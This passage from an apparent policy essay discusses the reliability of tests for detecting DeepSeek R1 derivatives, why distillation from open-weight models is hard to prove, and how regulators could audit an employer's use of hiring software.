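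Those are good results, but the models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than R1's 671 billion. The share of flags that are correct would also fall if derivatives were rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government tests 1,000 products, 20 of which derive from DeepSeek. If the test flagged 17 of those 20 and 2% of the other products, it would flag about 20 products wrongly and only 17 correctly. An agency could sensibly use such a test to decide whose weights to ask for, but not to impose a fine.

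Distillation is the hardest to prove, because OpenThinker shares its parameters with Qwen and not with R1. A model that gives its teacher's name as its own may have learned the name from text online, so records are better evidence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, American investigators who concluded that Chinese developers had distilled American models pointed to the proxy networks and fraudulent accounts used to collect the answers. Such evidence is available when the teacher's developer runs the model and keeps logs. But R1's weights are public, so anybody can generate a million answers on a private server without DeepSeek having a record of it.

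To check how an employer uses hiring software, a regulator would need the tool's scores and the employer's decisions, not the model's weights, because the employer changes only how it uses the tool. If the software recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters interview 97 of those and only three others, the score is unlikely to have been a minor factor. The recruiters might have reached the same view independently, so the regulator should also check whether they opened the applications the software had rejected.
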